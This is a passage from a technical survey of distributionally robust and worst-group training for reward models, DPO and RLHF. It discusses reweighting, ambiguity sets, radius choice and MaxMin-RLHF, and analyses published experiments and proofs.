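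Equal weights for the two parts would also give $\theta = 0$. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, some fixed weights give the same solution as worst-case training, but finding them amounts to solving the worst-case problem. When the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, the worst-case solution has a largest loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights gives a largest loss of 1.0. They also tested the usual choice, weights inversely proportional to group size. On two image datasets, it came within 6 points of DRO's worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for unweighted training and 77.7% for DRO.

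A single model must also trade off accuracy between groups that disagree about the same prompt, unless the prompt states who is asking. Training a separate model for each group removes this conflict but doesn't serve all groups equally well. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compares DPO models trained for individual demographic groups on a matched budget. Every group's model became better at choosing that group's most common answer, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened on all five dimensions studied, which included income, marital status and politics. Accuracy for low-income and never-married people started nearly level with that for their counterparts and ended higher.

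Limited data is another reason for unequal results, though not always a reason to reweight. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study a learner that faces a different mix of inputs after training. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true probabilities exactly, and enough data is available, ordinary training on $n$ examples has an excess loss of at most the order of

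$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

The matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much information an average example gives about the parameters, in the training mix and the new mix respectively. No other method can do better by more than a constant factor. Suppose the new mix consists entirely of a slice that made up 1% of the training data. The bound is about $100d/n$ if the slice depends on $d$ parameters of its own, and about $d/n$ if all prompts are equally informative about the same $d$ parameters.

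Bradley–Terry training is maximum likelihood, so this is an argument for keeping the average loss unchanged when the model is flexible enough and only the mix of prompts changes. The argument fails in the one-parameter example, where no $\theta$ fits both parts of the data, and for Xing's three responses, whose comparisons no set of scores can match. Ge and colleagues show that weighting can be better in some such cases.

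Prompts also trade off against each other when they share a limit on divergence from the reference policy. With a fixed $\beta$, the policy diverges on each prompt as far as the gain in score justifies, regardless of the other prompts. A developer who limits the average divergence instead has to divide it among prompts. Take two equally common prompts on which the reference policy's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around means of 0 and −1. Raising a mean by $m$ requires a divergence of $m^2/2$ nats. If the average divergence is limited to 0.5 nats, the average target raises both means by 1, to 1 and 0. The worst-case target uses most of the divergence on the second prompt and brings both means to 0.37. But this difference depends on the arbitrary offset between prompts. If 1 were added to every score on the second prompt, the two targets would agree.

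### Networks that fit every example

A network with enough parameters can fit all of its training data. If its loss is zero on every training example, it minimizes both the average and the worst-case loss on that data, though the two targets may still conflict on new prompts.

Sagawa and colleagues found this with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that a network had to classify by hair color. Blond men, the smallest of four groups, appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. With standard settings, networks trained for either target classified almost every training picture correctly, and both reached 41.1% test accuracy on their worst group. On the waterbird pictures, however, DRO reached 76.9% on the worst group and average training reached 60.0%, although both had fitted the training data perfectly.

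Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why the weights can stop mattering. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is training on the average loss.) Their results cover any method that repeatedly trains on a weighted average of the losses, including most forms of DRO, provided that the weights settle at positive values. For a linear model with squared loss, one step of gradient descent is

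$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle - y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$. The weights determine how far the model moves along each input $x_i$, but the total movement is always a combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the examples, so every weighting that reaches zero loss ends there.

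The earlier example shows this if the model predicts $\theta+\phi$ for the 90% and $\theta+\psi$ for the 10%, with ideal predictions of 1 and −1. Infinitely many parameter values fit both groups exactly. If all three parameters start at zero, training always ends at $\theta = 0$, $\phi = 1$ and $\psi = -1$, whether the groups are weighted 90 to 10 or 50 to 50.

A formula that Ramesh and colleagues derive for preference training has the same property. Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a relative of DPO that uses squared loss and aims for a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$ between the chosen and rejected responses. For a policy that is linear in its trainable parameters, the solution is

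$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W\,\mathbf{1},$$

where each row of $S$ holds the difference between the features of two responses, $W$ contains the weights and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. When there are more pairs than parameters, the weights generally matter. When the numbers are equal and $S$ is invertible, $W$ cancels and leaves $S^{-1}\mathbf{1}/(2\beta)$.

With log loss the parameters never settle, because larger score gaps always reduce the loss further. Zhai and colleagues show that a linear model's parameters still approach the direction that maximizes the smallest margin on any training example, regardless of how the examples are weighted. Training on average loss therefore approaches a kind of worst-case solution, but only for the training examples. Oversampling doesn't help either, according to *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning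 Under Class Imbalance* (2025), because gradient descent on log loss approaches the same limit.

Regularization, which discourages a close fit, changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to lower training performance visibly. For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the model's outputs differ from those of unregularized average training by at most the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The CelebA results show how much strong regularization can matter:

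| CelebA training | Worst group, average target | Worst group, DRO | All test pictures, average target | All test pictures, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |

Regularization alone made the worst group's results worse, because a network that cannot fit all the data fits the smallest groups worst under the average target. DRO prevents this. Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. On the waterbird pictures with strong regularization, adding this term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

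### Training that stops early

Weights affect how quickly a model learns each part of the data, even if they don't affect what it eventually learns. In the three-parameter example, both parts start with a loss of 1. If training stops when the learning rate times the number of steps equals 1, ordinary training reduces the majority loss to 0.01 but raises the minority loss to 1.22. Equal weights reduce both losses to 0.14.

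Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, observed a similar delay in a small network trained to recognize four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With a re-weighted loss, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, if common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, ordinary training takes about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones.

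Training of preference models usually stops early. *RLBFF* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry models trained for a single pass through the data because they are known to overfit after that. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in performance on a second pass, which it attributes to memorization. Malik and colleagues note that one pass is common practice, although several recent projects had strong results with two or more. The theorems about fully fitted networks therefore don't show that reweighting is useless for preference models. In a single pass, the loss on each comparison is also measured before the model has trained on it, so a high loss indicates a poor prediction on unseen data.

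Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, keep a running estimate of the loss on each data source. They add a bonus for sources not sampled recently and draw the next batch from the source with the highest total. In their DPO experiments, the source with the highest smoothed loss changed 31 times per 1,000 steps on average, so weights chosen in advance could not have tracked it, though some of those changes may be noise between sources with similar losses. They report better worst-group results than standard sampling in supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with almost no extra computation.

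Other evidence is less favorable. Zhai and colleagues point to tests on real applications in which reweighting methods did not perform significantly better than average-case training, even with early stopping. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weights affect large models less than small ones. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary DPO with its group-robust version on questions about European financial regulation. Both gave shorter answers and more accurate citations than supervised fine-tuning, by similar margins. The test had only 100 questions, so it could easily have missed a benefit for one group. Ramesh and colleagues themselves expect little benefit when groups are equally large and equally difficult.

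The source with the highest loss also doesn't always have the most room for improvement. If people split 60 to 40 on the pairs in one source and 90 to 10 on those in another, even a perfect model has a log loss of 0.67 on the first and 0.33 on the second. A target based on the largest loss will keep favoring the first source after the model has learned all it can from that source.

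## Training against shifts in the mix of prompts

Giving more weight to the data source with the highest loss requires sorting the data into sources first. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) avoids this step because it can reweight each comparison separately. Mandal and colleagues applied DRO to preference models, policy training and DPO. With a small radius, their preference models improved slightly on average but did worse on the hardest category of prompts. With the largest radius, the models did worse than random guessing.

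### One step of robust training

For the preference model, the target is

$$\min_r\; \max_{Q:\; d(Q,P)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim Q}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the training comparisons. The set of distributions $Q$ within the radius is called the ambiguity set. Mandal and colleagues mostly measure distance by total variation.

Each training step draws a small random batch of $n$ comparisons and computes the log loss $\ell_i$ of each. It then finds the weights $q_i$ that maximize $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$ while staying within a total-variation distance $\rho$ of equal weights, and updates the model's parameters using the weighted gradient $\sum_i q_i\nabla\ell_i$.

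Under total variation, the solution moves a total weight of $\rho$ from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest loss. With ten comparisons and $\rho = 0.2$, the worst comparison gets a weight of 0.3, the two best get none, and the other seven keep 0.1 each.

The worst comparison gets $1 + n\rho$ times its usual weight, so the same radius has a stronger effect in a larger batch. The preference models in these experiments trained on 16 comparisons per GPU. For a batch of 16, $\rho = 0.2$ multiplies the worst comparison's weight by 4.2.

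The method adds little computation, since training already computes the losses and the weights can be found by sorting them. The main drawback is that the model learns from less data at each step. A common measure of the effective number of examples, $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, falls from 16 to 8.7 at $\rho = 0.2$ and to 4.1 at $\rho = 0.4$. At $\rho = 1$, each step uses a single comparison.

In the robust policy step, the current policy generates one response to each prompt in a batch. The value of each response is its learned score minus the KL penalty term, and the prompts with the lowest values get extra weight. Because each prompt has only one response, a low value may reflect an unlucky sample rather than a difficult prompt. The theory uses a natural policy gradient update, which measures the size of a change by its effect on the response probabilities. In the experiments, Mandal and colleagues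 instead used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and multiplied its rewards by the weights.

Robust DPO follows the same steps as the robust preference model but uses the DPO loss instead of the log loss. Mandal and colleagues describe it as protection against shifts in prompts, but it again assigns weights to whole comparisons rather than to prompts alone.

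### What the guarantees assume

The guarantee for preference models applies when scores are a linear function of fixed features and the parameter vector has length at most $F$. Under these assumptions, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, with batches of about that size up to logarithmic factors, bring the worst-case loss within the order of $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. The constants are large enough that, for $F = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, reducing the error due to batch size below 0.1 would take about 480,000 comparisons per batch, more than the 400,000 in the training set.

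The proof also contains a mistake that matters for total variation, in its bound on how far the worst-case loss within a batch falls below the true worst-case loss. Suppose one comparison in a million has a loss of 5, all others have a loss of 0.1, and $\rho = 0.2$. The true worst-case loss is 1.08. But 99% of batches of 10,000 do not contain the bad comparison, so the worst-case loss within a batch averages only 0.11. The gap is 0.97, while the bound allows at most 0.76. The proof wrongly assumes that the root mean square of the weights is at most their average, when it is always at least that large. The guarantee for robust DPO uses the same bound. The problem does not arise with chi-squared distance, because its radius limits the root mean square of the weights.

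In practice, the method therefore minimizes the average of the worst-case losses within batches. This may be better than minimizing the exact target. At $\rho = 0.2$, the exact target would put a fifth of all weight on the single comparison, out of 400,000, with the highest loss, which could easily be a labeling mistake.

The guarantee for the policy step assumes, among other things, that every weight stays above some positive minimum. Exact total-variation weights violate this assumption once $\rho$ reaches $1/n$, because the prompt with the highest value then gets no weight. For a batch of eight, the size per GPU in the PPO experiments, this happens at $\rho = 0.125$. The guarantee also covers natural policy gradient, not PPO. If the policy can treat every prompt separately, robustness in this step changes nothing, as the previous section showed.

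### Extra weight for wrong labels

Because the ambiguity set covers whole comparisons, DRO can also give more weight to mislabeled pairs, which often have the highest losses, especially once the model has learned the right preference.

Suppose a batch contains 16 comparisons of the same kind, and one of the 16 raters picked the wrong response. If the model gives every pair the same score gap, the best gap under ordinary training is $\log 15$, or about 2.7 points. At $\rho = 0.2$, the wrong label has a weight of 0.26 and the best gap falls to 1.0. At $\rho = 0.4$, the best gap is only 0.15, and from about $\rho = 0.44$ upward it is zero, so the model scores every pair as a tie.

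More generally, if a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the worst case gives them a total weight of $p + \rho$, and the best gap is

$$\log\frac{1-p-\rho}{p+\rho}$$

as long as $p+\rho$ is below one half. Beyond that point, the best gap is zero. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a radius of 0.25 is enough to remove the preference completely. A model that can tell mislabeled pairs from others would avoid this effect, but it might do so by memorizing the mistakes.

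### Results for preference models

Mandal and colleagues trained preference models from Gemma-2B, a small open model by Google, on Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. They tested the models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In this test, a model must pick the better of two responses, so random guessing scores 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors from five runs.

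| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| DRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| DRO, $\rho = 0.2$ | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| DRO, $\rho = 0.4$ | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
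| DRO, $\rho = 1.0$ | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The best radius, 0.2, raised average accuracy by 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference. Accuracy on Reasoning rose by 4.6 points, nearly two standard errors. The statistically clearest change at this radius was a 2.5-point drop on Chat-Hard, which includes adversarially constructed pairs. Chat-Hard was already the category with the lowest accuracy, so the robust model is worse than the standard one when judged by its worst category.

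Mandal and colleagues report average accuracies by dataset and category, but not the worst-case loss that their method minimizes. One can estimate worst-case accuracy from the table by starting with equal weights for the four categories and moving 0.2 of the weight from Chat to Chat-Hard, the worst shift that a radius of 0.2 allows. The standard model then scores 62.0% and the robust one 62.1%.

Almost all of the gain in reasoning came from math problems, one of the seven reasoning subsets. In a single run, accuracy on the math subset rose from 47.7% to 61.7% at $\rho = 0.2$, while the average over the other six, which test programming in different languages, rose by about one point. Mandal and colleagues say it isn't obvious why DRO should help with reasoning.

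Results at large radii varied widely between runs. At $\rho = 0.4$, average accuracy over five runs was 61.0%, but a single run reported separately reached 74.6%, higher than standard training. At $\rho = 1.0$, the five-run average was 46.4% and the separately reported run reached 73.4%. Label noise may explain part of the decline between $\rho = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.4$, and training steps based on only a few effective examples may explain some of the instability.

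Training against shifts didn't improve the average score of a larger model, Mistral-7B. Standard training scored 79.3% in one run, compared with 77.6% at $\rho = 0.1$ and 78.8% at $\rho = 0.2$. The Chat-Hard score fell again, from 61.4% to 56.1% at $\rho = 0.2$.

### Results for PPO and DPO

For PPO, Mandal and colleagues used the same radius in the preference model and the policy step, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. They tested the policies on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two datasets not used in training, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. At $\rho = 0.1$, accuracy stayed at 59.8% on Unified-Feedback, rose from 66.9 ± 0.5% to 68.1 ± 0.3% on HHH-Alignment, and from 59.9 ± 0.3% to 61.6 ± 1.0% on MT-Bench. At $\rho = 0.2$, the best radius for preference models, all three accuracies were slightly below those of standard PPO.

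On RewardBench, a single run at $\rho = 0.1$ raised the PPO policy's average from 48.7% to 52.3%. Accuracy on the math subset rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, still far below random guessing, and the average over the six programming subsets fell by about four points. A policy is counted as right if it gives the better response a higher probability than the worse one. The test doesn't include responses that the policy would write itself, so the results are weak evidence about regret.

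Robust DPO had larger gains:

| DPO training, Gemma-2B | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.9 ± 0.02 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 0.05 |
| DRO, $\rho = 0.2$ | 61.7 ± 0.02 | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 62.5 ± 0.05 |
| DRO, $\rho = 0.4$ | 62.2 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.6 | 64.4 ± 0.9 |
| DRO, $\rho = 0.8$ | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 63.5 ± 1.2 |
| DRO, $\rho = 1.0$ | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 2.6 | 62.5 ± 0.5 |

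The improvement on Unified-Feedback is surprising because its test pairs come from the same distribution as the training data, where the average target should do at least as well. The robustly trained models may simply have learned faster, since pairs with high losses have larger gradients and the models trained for only one pass. If so, a higher learning rate might have given standard DPO some of the same benefit, and the gains on the other two datasets would be weaker evidence that robust training protects against shifts.

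### Other distances

Total variation is an extreme choice because it gives all the extra weight to one comparison. A KL set spreads the weight more evenly, with $q_i$ proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where the radius determines $\tau$. Under chi-squared distance, the weights grow linearly with the loss until some reach zero. For ten comparisons with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, radii that give similar worst-case losses lead to quite different weights. (The chi-squared distance here is half the average of $(nq_i - 1)^2$, the definition that Mandal and colleagues use.)

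| Distance | Radius | Weight of highest loss | Weight of lowest loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.72 |
| KL divergence | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Chi-squared | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

All three only reweight comparisons that are already in the data, so if the training set contains no questions about a new drug, no choice of weights will prepare the model for them. Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so its ambiguity set includes prompts that are absent from the data but close to prompts in it.

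Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO variants for both KL and Wasserstein distance. They were mainly concerned that users' preferences may differ from those of the people who labeled the data, for example because the users live in another region. The ambiguity set covers prompts, responses and labels together. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a normalizing constant, they prove that the error in the estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The error is measured from the best robust parameters, so the guarantee doesn't show that those parameters suit any particular group of users.

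Protection against nearby prompts assumes that nearby prompts call for the same answers. "How do I kill a frozen program?" and "How do I kill a houseguest?" share most of their words, but helpful instructions are harmless for the first and harmful for the second. If the distance measure put these two prompts close together, training would teach the model to prefer helpful instructions for both.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use separate radii for shifts between groups, in prompts and in labels. For prompts, their method searches for a small change to each prompt's embedding (the vector that represents it in the model) that increases the loss, while keeping the two responses and the label fixed. This search takes several extra gradient steps per batch. For labels, the worst case reverses a share $\rho$ of them. If the chosen response leads by $s > 0$ points, the robust loss is

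$$-\log\sigma(s) + \rho s,$$

which is lowest at $s = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ for $\rho$ below one half. This is the earlier formula for the best gap with $p = 0$. A radius of 0.05 limits the gap to about 2.9 points, whereas standard DPO on a pair with one recorded label would always favor a larger gap.

Jian and Yang also compared their method with standard DPO and the Wasserstein variant. When prompts, labels and group shares all shifted, average accuracy on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 82.6% for standard DPO, 84.2% for the Wasserstein variant and 85.3% for their own method. In the same test on LLaMA-3.2-1B, the Wasserstein variant scored 86.7%, below standard DPO's 87.4%. Worst-group accuracy showed the same reversal. The benefit of Wasserstein robustness therefore depended on the base model.

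The prompt-shift test replaced words with synonyms. Synonym replacement suits a method that perturbs individual prompts, but it doesn't test what happens when the share of dangerous requests rises from 2% to 20%.

### Uncertainty about labels alone

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues against ambiguity sets that cover prompts and responses as well as human preferences. Developers control how they collect prompts and responses, and the paper argues that more data reduces the uncertainty about both. Preferences remain noisy however much data developers collect. The broader sets can also put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses and slow down learning on the rest.

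This argument is strong for responses the developer's own model writes, but weaker for prompts. Developers can choose the prompts in their dataset but not the ones users will send, and an unlikely prompt may have the highest stakes.

Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer the first response, for instance from several raters or from repeated judgments by a language model. It moves this share against whichever response the policy currently favors, by up to

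$$\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits the chi-squared distance for a single pair. The formula gives the worst case directly, so the method needs no search and adds almost no computation.

With $\rho = 0.1$, the best score gap falls from 2.9 to 2.0 for a 95% majority and from 0.85 to 0.22 for a 70% majority. Below about 65%, the worst case can reverse the majority, so the best score gap is zero.

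In the earlier example of the dangerous dose, where only 40% of raters chose the safe answer, DPO-PRO would score the two answers as a tie instead of favoring the dangerous one. But it would also score a tie when a 60% majority was right. If only one person has labeled each pair, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the method reduces to standard DPO, unless the developer assumes some uncertainty about every label.

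Kim and colleagues tested the method by reversing preferences in UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons. They used another preference model's scores to define the true preferences. The table shows how often that model scored the trained policy's response above the dataset's preferred response.

| Training | No reversal | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
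| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO did better than the other methods at all noise levels on this measure, but their table shows standard DPO ahead with 30% of labels reversed. DPO-PRO's advantage with 60% reversed calls for caution, because most labels then favor the worse response and any method that learns less from them should do better. When GPT-4o mini judged the responses instead, standard DPO beat DPO-PRO with no labels reversed and with 30% reversed, and lost only with 60% reversed.

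In a second task, a language model wrote formulas that decide which mothers should get phone calls from a maternal health program. With clean labels, standard DPO had a win rate of 55.0% and DPO-PRO had 35.3%. With 30% of the labels reversed, DPO had 45.0% and DPO-PRO had 63.9%. Reversing labels should not make DPO-PRO better, so such a large improvement suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

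### Relative scores and regret

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, replace PPO and DPO with a regression. At step $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses to each prompt and the preference model scores both. Training then looks for a new policy $\pi$ that makes the following squared error small:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2,$$

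where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. In other words, the change in the log odds of the two responses should match $\eta$ times their difference in score. The robust version minimizes the highest average error over an ambiguity set.

The regression uses only differences in scores, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary offset between prompts that can distort Mandal and colleagues' robust policy step. But it still treats the learned scores as true.

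The extra computation depends on the distance used. KL sets require reweighting, chi-squared sets require a search over one number, and Wasserstein sets require a penalty on how sharply the error changes with the input. All three require new responses at every step, unlike DPO, but the method doesn't need the separate value network that PPO uses. Sahu and Wells prove that under favorable conditions the squared parameter error shrinks like $d/n$ for $d$ parameters and $n$ examples, the same rate as without robustness. Halving the parameter error then takes four times as much data instead of 16 times, and they show that this faster rate also holds for the methods of Xu and colleagues. They report better results than earlier robust and standard methods on preference mixtures that were not in the training data.

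The worst case can also range over preference models instead of data. One then judges a policy by its value under the least favorable preference model near the learned one, which offers some protection against errors in the scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that absolute value is not enough for this purpose and proposes robust regret. Suppose one plausible preference model gives every response the same very low score. That model determines the worst-case value, but every policy has zero regret under it. A regret target would therefore focus on preference models under which the choice of policy matters.

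*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) instead applies KL and chi-squared sets to spans of tokens within responses, so its worst case is over parts of an answer, such as a step in a calculation, rather than whole prompts.

### Choosing the radius

The effect of a given radius depends on the distance used. At a radius of 0.2, a slice with 0.01% of the prompts could grow to 20% under total variation, to about 4% under KL divergence and to about 0.6% under the chi-squared distance defined above. A developer who worries about a sudden surge in rare requests would need a much larger chi-squared radius than one who expects gradual changes among common topics. For Wasserstein distance, the effect of the radius also depends on the scale of the embeddings.

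One could derive the radius from an expected shift. If dangerous requests might rise from 2% to 10% of all prompts, a total-variation radius of 0.08 includes that change. But if the set is defined over individual comparisons, it also includes every other shift of 8% of the weight, such as a shift toward wrong labels on harmless requests. Allowing only the shares of named slices to change, as in the first comparison of models A and B, would rule out such shifts.

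In most experiments, Mandal and colleagues tried several radii and compared them on the same benchmarks that they used to report results, so the best figures may partly reflect luck. The best radius was 0.2 for Gemma preference models and 0.1 for PPO on MT-Bench, but 0.4 for DPO on MT-Bench and 0.8 for DPO on HHH-Alignment. A radius slightly above the best one can also do more harm than the best one does good. In one run with chi-squared distance and slightly different training data, the preference model's score rose from 73.0% with standard training to 74.5% at a radius of 0.2, then fell to 67.5% at 0.3.

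Kim and colleagues found that the best radius depends on the quality of the labels, which developers rarely know. Of the three values they tested, 0.008 got the best scores from the preference model when the labels were clean, and 0.1 got the best scores when 60% of the labels were reversed. Testing on a random sample of the training data would tend to favor a small radius, because such a sample contains no shift. A better test would hold out entire topics, choose the radius by the lowest accuracy on any of them, and measure the result on topics not used to make the choice.

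## Worst-case targets over groups of people

Disagreement between people is a harder problem than a shift in the mix of prompts. A shift doesn't change which answer to a given prompt is best, but when people want different answers to the same prompt, a policy without information about who is asking can't give everyone the answer they want.

Suppose 80% of users want blunt criticism of the essays they paste into a chatbot, and 20% want gentle criticism. A user's satisfaction is 1 with the preferred kind of answer and 0 with the other. If the chatbot is blunt with probability $p$, the majority's satisfaction is $p$, the minority's is $1-p$, and the average over all users is $0.2 + 0.6p$. Maximizing the average therefore gives $p = 1$. Maximin, which maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off group, gives $p = 0.5$.

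| Rule | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Proportional | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Maximin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Different answers for each group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row requires a policy that knows the user's group and can treat every prompt separately, in which case the average and worst-case targets agree. Otherwise, maximin lowers average satisfaction by an amount that depends on the size of the majority. Each rule gives the same answers whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so the reduction is 0.01 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

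Ordinary preference training produces a policy between those in the first two rows. A Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled labels scores the blunt answer $\log 4$, or about 1.4 points, higher. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, training with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ produces the proportional policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the minority's preferred answer about once in a million times.

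Maximin can select a single answer rather than a coin flip. If a frank but kind answer gave everyone a satisfaction of 0.7, maximin would select it, while the average target would still select the blunt answer. If it gave everyone 0.9, both targets would select it.

The result also depends on how people are grouped. Suppose the groups are men and women, and each group splits 80 to 20. Both groups are then equally satisfied at every $p$, so maximin over them gives the blunt answer every time. A worst-group target protects a minority only if preferences differ between the groups.

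### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with what they call an impossibility result. If group $u$ makes up a share $\eta(u)$ of the people and has preference probabilities $p_u$, a single preference model trained on pooled comparisons fits the mixture $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$. Group $u$ then loses value compared with a policy trained for it alone, and the theorem says that this loss is at least proportional to

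$$\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences stand out. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the total-variation distance between their preferences. If they are completely opposed, the expression is 0.8 for a 20% minority and 0.2 for the majority. The proof sketch squares the error in the scores, which would give the weaker factors 0.64 and 0.04, but the loss is positive either way. The name "impossibility" promises a little too much, since the problem isn't specific to single preference models. Maximin also leaves two opposed groups only half satisfied.

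Developers often don't know which group a labeler belongs to, so the method first fits several preference models by expectation-maximization (EM). EM repeatedly assigns each person to the model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together, then retrains each model on the comparisons from the people assigned to it. Developers have to choose the number of groups in advance.

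EM needs several comparisons per person to assign people to groups reliably. Suppose two groups lean 60 to 40 in opposite directions on every pair. Even with perfect models of both groups, EM would assign only 60% of people to the right group from one comparison each. That share rises to 73% with ten comparisons per person and 98% with a hundred.

The policy step then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

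Each training round computes every group's average score for the current policy, finds the group with the lowest average, and takes a PPO step to raise that group's average.

This comparison between groups is unreliable because each group's scores have an arbitrary offset. Adding 5 points to all of one group's scores could keep that group from ever counting as the worst. Before using maximin, developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group, for instance by setting the group's average score for the reference policy to zero.

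Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2 on movie reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of people preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on one pooled preference model wrote positive but wordy reviews, while the max-min policy wrote positive and short ones. The experiment shows that pooling can lose a minority's preference, but it doesn't test preferences that conflict, because a short positive review satisfies both groups.

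A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 simulate users with different tastes. The table shows a single preference model's accuracy for each group as one group came to outnumber the other. The last column is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the number of users in each group.

| Ratio of users | Larger group | Smaller group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
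| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy over all users would see no difference between the first and last rows, even though the smaller group's accuracy falls from 70% to below random guessing.

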